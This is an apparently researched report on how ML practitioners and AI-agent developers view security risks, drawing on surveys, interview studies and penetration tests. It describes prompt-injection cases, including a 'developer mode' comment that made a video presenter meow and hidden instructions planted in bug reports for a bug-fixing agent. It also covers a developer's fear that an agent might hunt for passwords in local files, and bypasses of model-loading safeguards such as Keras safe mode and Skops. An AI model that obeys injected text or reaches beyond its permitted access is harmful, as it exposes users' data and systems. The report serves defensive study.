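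Another survey of security professionals from the same summer gives a different impression. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, and Sounil Yu launched it in July 2026, and over 300 people answered. Zeltser's summary of the resulting *AI Security Decisions Report* says respondents worried most about the credentials that AI agents act with and about "runtime AI data", which covers the prompts, retrieved documents and memory that pass through an agent. Prompt injection reaches an agent through this data. The two results can both be right, because O'Reilly's figure is for a named attack, while Zeltser and Yu asked about assets, and a person may worry about an agent's data because of leaks, injected instructions or both.

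The precautions in the *AI Security Decisions Report* resemble those of 2020. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, and least often with products made specifically for AI security. The assets least likely to have a dedicated control were agents' credentials and runtime data, and the software that connects a model to its tools. The head of security or a central security team was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One respondent in eight said that several leaders shared the responsibility with no main owner, and another one in eight said that the organisation had not yet decided who was responsible. Zeltser found that respondents in this last group were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose head of security was accountable. However, the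 group is small, and undecided companies may have less AI to protect.

There seems to be no comparable survey of ML developers from 2025 or 2026. The nearest candidates study mixed or different groups:

- Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), from a company that sells protection for AI systems, pools people who work on AI development, deployment and security. It does not weight the answers, and it warns that small differences are only directional.
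- Snyk's *The Secure Path to AI-Powered Development* presents an O'Reilly report on software developers who use AI to write code. It states that 33 percent "have already been targeted by a prompt injection attack". A developer may not notice a successful injection, and may mistake an odd answer for one. Snyk sells tools for securing code.

Other surveys cover narrower questions. They include a survey of 271 people about attackers' access, several surveys of people who build AI agents, and a survey of 12 people at Carnegie Mellon University.

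### How uncertain is 11 percent?

Suppose O'Reilly had drawn its 209 respondents at random from all security professionals. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share who named prompt injection would be

0.11 ± 1.96 × √(0.11 × 0.89 / 209) = 0.11 ± 0.042,

or roughly 7 to 15 percent. This margin covers only the luck of the draw, meaning that another random sample would have contained different people.

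Relying on volunteers adds a larger uncertainty, because people's opinions on the subject may affect whether they answer. Suppose people who worry about prompt injection are twice as likely as others to answer a survey on AI security. If 11 percent of respondents say they worry about it, the true share would be about 6 percent. If worried people are instead half as likely to answer, perhaps because they are busy securing their systems, the true share would be about 20 percent. Adding the sampling error widens the range to between about 3.5 and 26 percent. Nobody knows whether the factor of two is right, because the people who didn't respond can't be compared with those who did.

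A larger sample of 20,900 volunteers would shrink the sampling error to 0.4 percentage points, but the true share could still be anywhere from about 6 to 20 percent under the same assumptions.

Two of the surveys probably make practitioners look more aware than they are. Boenisch and colleagues accepted that an unpaid survey might attract people already interested in security, and only about 6 percent of those who clicked on their link finished. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had no experience of the topic or saw no relevance to their field. The direction of the error is harder to guess for incidents, because a company that has suffered an attack may be keener to discuss it or may forbid its staff to do so. One person refused to take part on grounds of confidentiality.

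The *AI Security Decisions Report* has a similar gap. In the call for participants, Zeltser asked readers to pass the survey to "a peer who owns AI security." Organisations where nobody owns it were less likely to receive the survey, so the share that has not settled who is accountable may well be higher than one in eight.

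## Why do practitioners leave models undefended?

Few practitioners in the surveys had defended their models against attacks, but questionnaires reveal little about why. The most detailed answer comes from 21 interviews that Mink and colleagues published in August 2023. The participants rarely had a reason to learn about attacks on models and could seldom tell whether their own were vulnerable. Most also worked for companies that made nobody responsible for defending models and rewarded other goals.

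Earlier studies mostly attributed undefended models to practitioners' lack of knowledge. These interviews, together with a 2024 study of privacy work in AI products, suggest that weak incentives also contribute, and that they partly explain that lack of knowledge.

### Who took part

Although Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, only three of the 21 participants described themselves as freelancers, contractors or self-employed. Twelve had full-time jobs, one had a part-time job, three were students and two were looking for work. Their projects included sales forecasts, credit scores and image classification. Their average age was 27, and they had a median of three years' experience.

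The job advertisement did not mention security or privacy, so people interested in those subjects had no special reason to apply, which is an advantage over the surveys. Nearly half of the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning (AML), and only one had implemented a defence. Some confused AML with generative adversarial networks, a technique that trains two models against each other and is not an attack.

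### Nobody requires them to learn about attacks

Machine-learning researchers publish more than anyone can read, so participants mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, which almost never included AML. P15, a data engineer at a contracting company, took security certifications to reassure large clients, but the certifications did not cover attacks on models. Mink and colleagues knew of no commercial certification that did, so a client could not have demanded one. The general security training that companies assigned covered topics such as passwords and phishing.

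P07, a data scientist in military intelligence, was the only participant who remembered being assigned a task that explicitly considered AML, and the only one with colleagues who specialised in machine-learning security. P07 said that attacks were common in this field. Even there, clients often did not ask for protection, and P07's team had to persuade data suppliers that the attacks were real. Clients who don't know about an attack are unlikely to pay anyone to prevent it.

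Three participants had come across AML at university. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Others had heard of AML by chance, through podcasts or social media. Research papers contained more detail, but P07 guessed that only one practitioner in ten could read them.

Participants also differed in whether they wanted to know more. After the interviewers' explanation, P14 talked about finding a course. P13 considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

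### They cannot assess their own exposure

Only one of the 21 participants reported testing a model against AML attacks before release, and none reported monitoring a model for them. The others relied on ordinary measures such as accuracy.

Some participants did try to break their models. P05 asked colleagues to feed a model any input they could think of, and promised "a treat if you can break the model". Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. The teams were right to try this, but they had no systematic method. Their tests can expose accidental failures, and perhaps some crude attacks, but are unlikely to find the small, calculated changes used in many evasion attacks.

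Monitoring had a similar gap. P15's team sometimes compared its current data with data from a month earlier. This could reveal poisoning that shifts the data as a whole, but it would probably miss a single altered input. P10's team investigated when a client complained of errors, by which time an attack would already have done some damage.

P15 also misjudged what an attacker would need. The company offered its models through an API, yet P15 thought evasion required deep access to the company's backend (its internal servers and data). Bieringer and colleagues had heard similar claims, but in P15's case it is clear that outsiders could query the model. Mink and colleagues therefore concluded that the system was vulnerable, although they did not test it.

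P08, a data scientist and manager in banking, had heard about adversarial machine learning on podcasts but still felt safe. The bank had trained its models on sensitive financial data, and its clients could submit inputs and receive the results. P08 expected the security team to stop an attack before it reached the model. But a dishonest client would already have permission to query the model and could try to extract the data that way.

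The same misunderstandings appeared when the interviewers explained AML to participants, and cleared up only after detailed discussion. A short awareness course could therefore teach developers the word "evasion" without correcting their belief that a password prevents it.

The finding that nobody monitored for attacks depends on what participants knew about their own companies. P15 admitted not knowing what other teams were doing. Some companies may have had security staff who monitored the models for attacks without telling the people who built them.

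### Their organisations separate the work and reward other goals

An attack on a model can begin in one team's work and cause harm in another's. A poisoned record, for example, enters during data collection but may do no harm until the model is in use. P02, a data scientist, trained models on a client's data without knowing what security checks the data engineers had made. P13, a data engineer, knew little about the models that others would build from the data. Neither could have written a threat model for the whole pipeline alone. Practitioners often had little contact with security specialists either, and P08 had never worked on a project with the bank's information security team.

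Only one participant reported having a dedicated adversarial machine learning team. When the interviewers asked who should deal with attacks, P17 named the security programmer and P01 suggested the web developers. P20 thought the owner of the company would be responsible for a breach, but had removed private information from a dataset without being told to. A company can't rely on its employees to take such precautions on their own initiative.

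Participants also named costs that would make defences hard to justify:

- **Time.** P17 said that short project schedules left no time or energy for developing defences.
- **Money.** P07 estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, and that all the resources would cost millions of dollars a year.
- **Accuracy.** P11 said that a bank would not accept a less accurate model, because errors cost it money. P17 thought customers would accept some loss of accuracy if an attack could make the whole project collapse.

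Most of these answers are predictions, since only one participant had implemented a defence and some had learned what AML was earlier in the interview. People who have never attempted a task may well name time and money as obstacles because these limit most work. The accounts of separate teams and unassigned responsibility are stronger evidence, because in them participants described their own workplaces.

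Participants also said they would look for ready-made defences. Several toolkits existed, but none of the participants knew of any. Some of the organisations that told Siva Kumar and colleagues they lacked the right tools may not have known what was available either.

### What legal requirements changed in privacy work

Privacy is a useful comparison because the law already requires companies to address it. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 companies about privacy work on consumer AI products. All had taken part in discussions of user privacy, so they were probably more aware of it than most developers.

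The table shows how many participants mentioned each reason for doing privacy work and each obstacle to it. Participants could mention several, and some may have faced obstacles they didn't mention.

| Reason or obstacle | Participants out of 35 |
|---|---|
| **Reasons for privacy work** | |
| Compliance with laws and policies | 19 |
| Business interests, such as winning or reassuring clients | 9 |
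| Social responsibility | 5 |
| **Obstacles to privacy work** | |
| Extra engineering work | 19 |
| Features and user experience come first | 9 |
| Career incentives | 7 |
| Conflict with business objectives | 7 |
| Worse model performance | 7 |
| Rigid compliance requirements | 6 |
| Lack of privacy education in the organisation | 6 |
| Another team owns privacy | 5 |
| Lack of power to influence decisions | 3 |

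Practitioners could use compliance to justify spending time on privacy, but their colleagues could also use it to justify stopping once the product met the minimum. When one lead designer argued for going further, she or he met resistance because the product was already compliant. A technical lead said that people who did privacy work properly completed less of their other work and were promoted more slowly. These practitioners knew about the privacy problems, but addressing them could harm their careers.

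Participants had not learned much about attacks on models from the legal pressure. Eighteen mentioned compulsory privacy training, which they often described as generic. None discussed attacks that reconstruct personal data from a trained model, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether participants were unaware of these attacks or worked with procedures that did not address them. Most of Boenisch's European respondents had likewise reported that legal requirements had no effect on their ML security. Developers may comply with a legal requirement without looking for threats it does not cover.

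### Missing knowledge or missing incentives?

A simple calculation shows how the two explanations differ. Let *p* be the chance of a successful attack in a year and *L* the company's loss if one happens. Let *d* be the share of the risk that a defence removes, and *c* its yearly cost, including any lost accuracy. The defence pays for itself if

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a bank could halve the risk of a $10 million loss by spending $200,000 a year on a defence. Its developers believe that an attacker would have to break into its servers, so they put the chance of an attack at 1 percent a year. The defence appears to be worth 0.5 × 0.01 × $10 million = $50,000 a year, so they reject it. Later they learn that any customer could carry out the attack, and they raise their estimate to 10 percent. The defence now appears to be worth $500,000 a year, which is more than it costs, so they adopt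 it.

But if the customers would bear $8 million of the loss, the defence would be worth only 0.5 × 0.1 × $2 million = $100,000 a year to the bank. Even well-informed developers would then have a financial reason to leave the model undefended, unless a regulator or contract made the bank pay for its customers' losses. And if the defence were worth buying, a developer promoted for launching products quickly might still not propose it.

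P15 and P08 both felt safe because they misunderstood how attacks work, which is good evidence for the knowledge explanation. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also argues that the security of ML systems depends largely on practitioners' awareness and education, which it considers generally low. It attributes this to scarce university teaching and inadequate standards. The paper is recent, but part of its evidence is the survey from 2020.

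Other studies suggest that knowledge is not enough. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe between June and August 2024. The developers generally knew about ways to reduce privacy risks, but reported little use of them beyond a few methods such as anonymisation. Thirteen had doctorates, and the researchers sent everyone the interview questions in advance, so the group may seem better informed than developers in general, which makes the low adoption harder to blame on ignorance. Poor incentives are not the only other possible cause, because some privacy techniques are expensive or make a model less useful.

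*Machine Learning Security in Industry* reports a link between expecting attacks and having defences, but this does not show whether practitioners leave models undefended because they lack knowledge or because they lack incentive. An organisation that expects an attack may be better informed, or it may have more to lose. No study has compared teams that understand attacks equally well but have different incentives to prevent them.

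Missing knowledge and missing incentives also reinforce each other. Practitioners in Mink's study learned what their employers and clients asked for, so the lack of incentives helped to produce the lack of knowledge. The clients often asked for nothing because they didn't know about the attacks. Missing knowledge best explains why many teams never considered a defence. Teams that know of one may still not adopt it, most likely because they lack incentives.

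Some undefended models may not need a defence. *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023) found that researchers often assume attackers have information that is not frequently available in practice. An attack that depends on such information may be unlikely, and a developer who understands it can reasonably decide not to defend against it.

### Remedies

If missing knowledge is the cause, education should help. Mink and colleagues recommend adding AML to required undergraduate courses and teaching defences as well as attacks. They also want learning materials to state clearly when an attack is possible and which defences work against it. Such materials might have corrected P15's mistake.

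If the problem lies in incentives, companies need to make someone responsible for defending models against attacks and set aside time for the work. Mink and colleagues suggest supporting and rewarding "champions", people who promote security within an ML team. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for building security into the development and operation of ML systems, assigns security responsibilities to named roles, one of which coordinates data scientists, data engineers and software engineers and monitors the model after release. This could bridge the gap between people like P02 and P13, but it would not help P17 unless the project schedule also changed.

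Defences built into popular libraries and cloud platforms would address both causes, because they would take less time and specialist knowledge to use. P01 said they would look for a Python package, and P13 would look first at what Google Cloud offered. Mink and colleagues also recommend light monitoring as a first step, since it doesn't have to reduce accuracy and can show managers whether attacks are happening. In the bank example, it would give managers a better estimate of *p*.

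*Envisioning and Mitigating Privacy Risks for Consumer-Facing AI Product Concepts* (Lee) presents Privy, a tool that uses generative AI to help people without privacy expertise identify risks in a planned product and propose ways to reduce them. Twenty-four practitioners tried it and reported better awareness, motivation and ability in privacy work. Thirteen independent privacy experts rated the assessments as high quality, which is better evidence of ability than the practitioners' own reports. The improvement in motivation is less certain, because a tool can make it easier to describe a risk without making an employer more willing to delay a product.

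### What carries over to 2026

Most participants had jobs and described work inside companies, so recruiting them through Upwork limits the study less than it might seem to. Their projects are a bigger limitation, because no participant described building a general-purpose language model or an AI agent, and the study did not cover prompt injection.

The organisational barriers seem the most likely to have lasted, since deadlines and unclear responsibilities don't depend on the type of model. Some organisations in Zeltser and Yu's 2026 survey still had nobody clearly responsible for AI security. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming generative AI, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. They found that resistance and inertia within organisations made this testing less effective. Giving someone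 the job of finding weaknesses is therefore not enough if the organisation doesn't support the work. However, these participants mainly looked for harmful output, and some were university researchers, so the study only indirectly supports Mink's findings about attacks on companies' models.

The barriers to learning and assessment have probably changed more. A developer can try a simple prompt injection by typing a sentence, without reading a research paper or calculating a change to an image. Lack of technical skill is therefore a less plausible reason for skipping that test, although passing it would be little evidence that the model could resist a determined attacker. Developers who buy access to a language model can also leave its security to the supplier, much as P17 left it to the security programmer. Better communication between teams would not help independent developers, who may have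 no security team.

No interview study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Mink's questions with people who build on language models. Klymenko's study comes closest, because its participants worked with generative models. They too said they were not ready to deal with future privacy risks. They blamed unclear regulation and the difficulty of predicting how people will use a model, and a course on known attacks would not fix either problem.

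## How do developers of language-model agents see the risks?

In a 2026 interview study, independent developers of AI agents worried mostly about what their agents might say to users. Few considered that a stranger might give the agent instructions. AI developers in Europe, most of them company staff, seemed to know more about attacks and defences but often did not act on that knowledge. The contrast is weaker than it looks, partly because the two groups answered different questions and partly because tests of two company products uncovered assumptions much like those of the independent developers.

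### Twenty-eight developers without an employer

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, interviewed 28 Chinese developers who had built at least one AI agent independently. They had started their projects themselves, alone or in small teams, and answered to no client or employer. Their agents covered education, healthcare, finance, emotional support and other fields. Thirteen used their own tools or called a language model directly, and eight used low-code platforms such as Coze, which require little programming.

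Twenty participants joined through the social network Rednote and six through the messaging service WeChat. Recruitment ran from May to July, presumably in 2025, since the paper appeared in June 2026. Interviews lasted 40 minutes on average, and participants received 360 yuan, about $50. Only one participant had a background in security or privacy. Eight were students, and the others included engineers, researchers, two teachers and a news worker.

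The interviewers first asked open questions about privacy and security problems in each participant's own agent. They avoided technical terms until participants had described the threats they could think of. Later they named several attacks, including prompt injection and data poisoning, and asked whether the agent might be vulnerable to them.

### Harmful answers and hidden instructions

Sixteen participants saw themselves as their users' peers and their projects as exploration or a passion, not formal production. They tended to judge a risk by whether users would notice it and mind. P11, for example, decided not to use camera data because many users would then have refused to adopt the system.

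The dangers participants described were mostly bad answers. P2 worried that an educational agent would give wrong information. P19 imagined a child who had read about bombs asking how to make one. Participants also worried about hallucination, in which a language model presents something false as fact. To make their agents more reliable, ten participants restricted them to fixed workflows. A fixed workflow can also limit what an attacker's instructions achieve, so some of these developers may have had a partial defence without thinking of it as one, like the companies in Bieringer's interviews that kept people checking the model's work.

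P2 was the only participant to bring up prompt injection without being asked, and compared it to older attacks on databases. Eight participants recognised that someone could attack an agent through what they typed. P22 mentioned people stealing the developer's prompts. P24 described a viewer who typed "developer mode" into the comments on a video and told the digital presenter that it was now a cat and should meow 100 times, and the presenter began to meow. The same trick could cause real harm if used on an agent that can open customer records.

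Eleven participants did not know of risks such as model evasion or reverse engineering (working out or copying a model from its answers), even when the interviewers asked about them directly. The published interview script has no question about either risk, so the interviewers probably raised them in follow-up questions. It is unclear how much the interviewers explained.

This gap is probably less serious than the one about prompt injection. Many participants built on someone else's model, and its theft would mainly hurt the owner. The participants' own assets were their prompts, stored documents and users' data, all of which an attacker might reach through injected instructions.

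Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants mistook the limitations of language models for security and privacy risks. The language of the interviews may have contributed to this impression. The researchers translated the quotations into English, and the usual Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. Someone asked about an agent's *anquan* could reasonably answer that it might tell a child how to make a bomb. But the ambiguity cannot explain why only one participant brought up prompt injection without being asked about it, since prompt injection is a danger in either sense.

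A better explanation may be where participants learned about risks. They relied on social media, colleagues, their own experience and feedback from users. P19 asked users whether they thought the models leaked their private information, and P5 interviewed parents before building an agent for children. Users can see and complain about a false or offensive answer, but they are much less likely to notice an injected instruction that makes the agent send their data elsewhere.

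### Trust in providers

P8 said that developers were ultimately responsible for security and privacy, and other participants agreed that they had a duty. But nine participants put the work off until the product grew or a concrete threat appeared. Ten shifted at least part of the responsibility to others. P11 held providers responsible for anything that happened on their platforms or cloud services. P10 thought companies such as OpenAI had more responsibility because they were bigger, and P19 held users responsible for how they used an agent.

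The providers did not necessarily accept this responsibility. P11 had noticed that platforms made developers agree at registration that the platform was not responsible for problems. Other participants may not have known what they had agreed to, because 21 of the 28 rarely read formal documents such as privacy policies before connecting an outside service. P10 did not read them carefully because the project needed the service regardless of the terms.

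That makes sense if the only decision is whether to use the service. But a developer who has to use it still needs to know what it stores and for how long, to decide what to send. Trusting a service also differs from trusting a downloaded model or library, which a developer can at least inspect.

Six participants said they had not added protective controls on their own servers because they assumed reputable services were secure by default. A provider may protect its servers well without protecting the agent. The developer decides whether an agent can read strangers' emails and forward private messages, and so is in the best position to restrict it.

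Some participants felt they had no real choice but to trust the large providers. They often could not run a capable language model on their own machines, and nine participants named limited time, money or computing power as obstacles to security and privacy work. P22 thought that anyone who could not run a model locally would inevitably send private information to a remote provider. Thirteen participants described the platforms as opaque, and P18 said that neither developers nor users knew how the providers managed private data.

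Developers who depend on a provider still make some decisions themselves. Nine participants had devised their own ways to find and remove sensitive information, which developers can do before sending data to the provider. But 13 admitted that they sent user data to outside services or stored it without encryption. The lack of alternatives doesn't excuse the unencrypted storage, because developers can encrypt stored data without changing providers.

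As in the earlier interview studies, these counts are not rates for developers in general, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers may have been more engaged than other developers. The study is better evidence that some developers release agents to the public without knowing about some of the main attacks, and of how they justify relying on providers.

### The contrast with European developers

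Zhang and colleagues contrast their participants with ML practitioners in earlier studies, who they say had "broad threat awareness". They cite studies by Siva Kumar, Boenisch, Bieringer and Mink as evidence, but these mostly found that practitioners knew little about attacks on models. The contrast with Klymenko and colleagues' European participants is more plausible, because those participants could discuss advanced privacy risks and many of the defences against them.

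| | Zhang and colleagues | Klymenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 independent developers in China | 25 AI developers, mostly company staff, in Europe (one worked from India) |
| Education | One had a background in security or privacy | 24 had a master's degree or doctorate, and three were senior privacy engineers |
| Subject | Security and privacy of the participant's own agent | Privacy risks of general-purpose AI |
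| Preparation | Interviewers avoided technical terms at first | Participants received the full interview guide beforehand |
| Help during the interview | Later questions named several attacks | Interviewers showed descriptions of five kinds of risk and a list of defences |

The European participants could therefore prepare even for the initial open question about privacy risks, while the Chinese developers had to think of attacks on the spot. The two groups may have differed less on privacy than the main results suggest, since 15 of the Chinese developers acknowledged the risk of data leaks.

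The European developers also gave attackers a fairly low priority. Klymenko and colleagues asked them to rank five kinds of privacy risk by urgency. "Adversarial inference and inversion", which covers attempts to extract training data or details of a model through queries, had the lowest average priority, with a mean rank of 3.28, where 1 is the most urgent. Only one participant put it first. But the differences were small, and only four participants put it last. The 25 participants agreed little, producing 23 different orderings.

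Five participants said such attacks were uncommon and hard to carry out. I13, a privacy engineer, thought most people have good intentions and that developers should focus on the unintentional risks that affect them. Cahalan made a similar argument about engineers. I16 argued that a public system would probably attract many attacks but a more controlled environment would not. I16's argument is a better reason to give the attacks a low priority, because it depends on who can reach the system.

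The participants found some defences hard to put into practice. They saw homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it, as slow, expensive and of doubtful use for AI models. Nine discussed federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data, but few had used it. Five described difficulties in applying it, particularly in defining the threat model, which includes the attackers it should stop.

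Google partly funded the study, and three of the six authors worked there. Google supplies AI models, so it has an interest in how people divide responsibility between providers and developers. Participants most often named governments (nine) and AI providers (eight) as ultimately responsible for privacy.

### Training, regulation or company setting

Training is a plausible reason why the European developers knew more. Fourteen of them had worked with AI for at least ten years, and nearly all had advanced degrees. A few of the Chinese participants also described what they had learned through training, including one who had learned at a company how to counter prompt injection. (The paper labels this person P30, although its list of participants ends at P28.) But people can be educated in AI without being educated in security. The developer who raised prompt injection unprompted, P2, was a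 student, and several of the researchers in the sample did not raise it.

Regulation could matter too. P2 contrasted the situation in China with the General Data Protection Regulation, which P2 thought stated clearly what developers had to do. Eleven participants said their products received little or no legal or regulatory auditing, largely because they distributed the products through informal groups instead of app stores. China has had its own personal information law since 2021, so the difference lies more in whether developers know the rules and expect anyone to enforce them than in whether rules exist.

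The European developers found their own rules less clear. Fourteen of the 25 hoped for better regulations, standards or guidelines, and one developer, I7, complained of a lack of clear advice on what was acceptable. Data protection law also gives them little reason to think about an email that hijacks an agent.

A company can provide colleagues, reviews and a security team. Independent developers lack these, which would explain why they turned to users and chatbots for advice. But company staff in Mink's interviews also passed on responsibility, leaving attacks to the security team much as the independent developers left them to the platform. Working at a company may therefore change who a developer relies on without making anyone responsible for defending the model.

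No study separates the three explanations. A study could do so by, for example, asking independent developers in Europe and company developers in China the same interview questions. On current evidence, training is the most convincing explanation for the difference in knowledge, but none of the three factors guarantees that developers will act on what they know.

### Two company products under attack

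Penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses, offer some evidence of how company developers act. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe two that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. One targeted an assistant that diagnosed and fixed bugs in software projects, and the other targeted a platform on which customers built their own agents. Both products were proprietary, and developers of such products usually work under stricter coding standards and reviews than open-source developers do. In both tests, the team still ran its own code on the computers that hosted the agents.

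The bug-fixing agent started work when a project's owner marked a bug report for it. An outsider who could file a report could include hidden instructions, so that the owner saw a harmless report while the agent read the full text. The development team said that by marking the report, users were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent," even though owners couldn't see the hidden instructions they were supposedly consenting to.

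The team had also limited the assistant to a list of permitted commands, but it had built the list from commands the assistant often used in benchmark tests. Like the spam filter, the list reflected ordinary use and did not account for what an attacker could do. The testers found permitted commands that they could misuse.

The same team trusted its cloud systems because they had hosted other applications safely. The team's monitoring could detect suspicious activity from outside, but the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service and raised no alarm. Bieringer's participants had pictured an intruder who must get past the company's defences, but an agent is already inside those defences and takes in text from strangers.

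The agent-building platform's developers had imposed few restrictions because they assumed that customers would add safeguards before launching anything. P11 had expected the platform to take responsibility for what happened on it. If developers on both sides expect the other to handle safety, nobody adds the safeguards.

The testers attacked only two products, too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and they asked the teams about their precautions only after the attacks had succeeded. But the findings do not depend on developers' accounts of their own skill, and they show that formal reviews within a company are not enough to prevent these weaknesses.

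Eykholt and colleagues also examined the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can operate its user's computer. Its developers recognised the danger and had added several layers of defence. Even so, the assistant's main session ran without isolation by default, and the permission rules were so complicated that users could easily set them wrongly. Much of the risk came from the same power that made the assistant useful. The researchers want ready-made isolated environments that developers can add without becoming experts.

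### Permissions and credentials

An attacker who injects instructions into an agent can use whatever permissions the agent has. A developer who grants permissions is therefore also deciding what a successful attacker could read or change, which is part of the threat model.

Suppose an agent files receipts in a company's accounting system for five minutes each evening. A thief who steals an access key that never expires can use it until somebody notices, but a key that expires after each task works for at most five minutes. If the agent's key also opens the payroll system, the thief can read everyone's salary. Broad permissions can cause harm even without an attacker. P18 feared that an agent unable to finish a task by normal means might look for database passwords in local files.

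Two technology companies, 1Password and Postman, published surveys on permissions in 2026, and both benefit if readers conclude that companies have lost control of their agents' access. 1Password sells software for managing passwords and other credentials. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) ends by promoting the company's access product, and 1Password has also used the results to promote another of its products. Postman sells tools for building and managing APIs and advertises a product to "manage and control AI agents in production".

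Between 26 May and 3 June 2026, 1Password surveyed 1,000 full-time employees at American firms with at least 250 staff. Half were developers or engineers, and half worked in IT or security. Among the developers, 40 percent gave agents persistent access, which continues after the task ends, and 24 percent wrote credentials directly into code or settings. Sixty-five percent said their employer expected or encouraged them to use agents, but only 33 percent said they had a secure way to do so. Like Mink's interviews, these results suggest that incentives are part of the problem.

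The answers from IT and security staff also suggest that poor habits don't come only from a lack of security training, since these staff did no better than developers. Twenty-six percent of them wrote credentials into code or settings, slightly more than among developers, and 27 percent shared credentials through messaging tools or email, compared with 20 percent of developers. They may handle more credentials, since they also reported using more storage methods.

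Atwell also reports that 47 percent of developers had seen an agent take an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content, and equates this with prompt injection. Only one of Zhang's 28 participants mentioned the problem unprompted, whereas the developers in Atwell's survey were agreeing with a ready-made description. That description also doesn't require an attacker, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder after reading an outdated installation guide would fit. The result is better evidence that agents confuse information with instructions than that nearly half of developers have experienced an attack.

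Responsibility was as unclear in these large firms as it was among the independent developers. Asked who was accountable for an agent's actions in practice, 24 percent of respondents named team or department leaders, 19 percent the person using the agent, 17 percent the company's leadership and 13 percent the security team. Five percent named the agent itself. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, Jason Meller of 1Password argues that whoever authorised the agent's access should be accountable. The rule suits 1Password, which is building a system that links each credential to the person who authorised it. It would also make sense without the product, because that person can narrow the permissions before anything goes wrong.

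Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* reports on a Postman survey of nearly 9,000 developers, software architects and executives. About four in ten had not decided how to manage agents' credentials and identities, and only 9 percent had a process for retiring an agent. About a third of companies gave each agent its own identity, while three in ten let agents use the same credentials as other programs. With shared credentials, a company may be unable to tell from its records which program requested a file, and it cannot cut off the agent without cutting off the other programs too.

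Some respondents may have had little reason to settle these questions yet, since only a quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production. But sharing credentials was more common among the organisations that seemed best prepared. Of the companies that called themselves "API-first", which design the interface before the software around it, 43.2 percent let agents use ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0 percent of companies that did not work this way at all. The API-first companies ran many more agents, which probably explains some of the difference. They were also more likely to keep a list of their agents and give each its own identity, so a company can apparently follow good practice for some agents but not others. However, executives and directors made up much of the API-first group, and they may not know what their developers do each day.

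The respondents worried most about agents reaching data or services without authorisation. In the previous year's edition, Postman reported that 50.8 percent of developers worried about unauthorised or excessive API calls by agents. Like the European developers, many of these respondents could name a risk that their organisations had so far done little to limit.

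## Do developers check the models and software they take from others?

No large study has observed how often developers inspect a model before loading it. Indirect evidence suggests that many rely on the name of a setting, a label on a website or a supplier's reputation. This can be reasonable, because few developers have the time or skill to inspect everything they download. But some think these assurances cover more than they do, and suppliers leave certain risks to the customer.

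### Why loading a model can run code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, and a description of how to combine them. Developers often download models from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face, which hosted about 2.1 million of them in January 2026. Two common ways of loading a model also run code that came with it, even though the download may seem to be only data, like a photograph.

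Some models are saved in pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can call almost any Python function. An attacker can add an instruction that runs a system command, and the developer's computer will carry it out while loading the model. According to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), people have been publicising this danger since 2011.

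A model can also come with Python code because its design is too new for the standard libraries to run. The author puts the missing code in the model's repository (its folder on the hub), and developers who use Hugging Face's transformers library let it run by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then has the same access to files and the network as any other program they start.

Three kinds of protection each cover part of the problem:

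- A restricted format has no room for instructions. SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only weights.
- A restricted loader refuses to call functions that are not on an approved list. The PyTorch framework has one for pickle files and made it the default in version 2.6.
- A scanner on the hub searches uploaded files for known danger signs, such as a call to a function that runs system commands. It can miss an attack that uses a function missing from its list.

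Pickle files remain common despite these protections. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them in about 45 percent of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. They also examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4 percent contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. Some library maintainers therefore switch the restricted loader off. Flair, a library for processing text, does this inside its own loading function, so developers who call that function may never learn that the maintainers have switched it off.

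### Flaws in features advertised as safe

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) audited how five popular frameworks save and load models, and what five hubs do to protect their users. Seven of the 13 framework settings it compared offered some protection. Hugging Face was the only hub that documented automatic scanning.

Several of the protections shift the risk elsewhere. A developer who loads only the weights still has to get the code that defines the model, and that code may be malicious. Skops, a library for sharing models built with the scikit-learn framework, lists the components it doesn't recognise for the developer to approve, so the developer has to judge whether they are safe.

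The researchers then looked for flaws in Skops and in the "safe mode" of Keras, another framework, both of which were advertised as secure ways to load a complete model. Both use JSON, a text format for data, instead of pickle. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in each, that let a malicious model run any code the attacker chose.

In one Keras attack, the JSON file named a Python function for running system commands where Keras expected a layer of the model, and Keras called the function. Keras's developers responded by allowing only approved modules, mainly Keras's own. The researchers got around this by using Keras's internal functions to turn safe mode off during loading. They also found that Keras ignored the safe mode setting without warning when it loaded an older file format.

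Two of the Skops flaws arose because Skops checked one name and ran another. A developer could approve a harmless-looking component and run a dangerous function instead. The remaining flaw affected people creating a model card, the page that documents a model. If the model file was not a ZIP archive, Skops loaded it with an unprotected, pickle-based tool.

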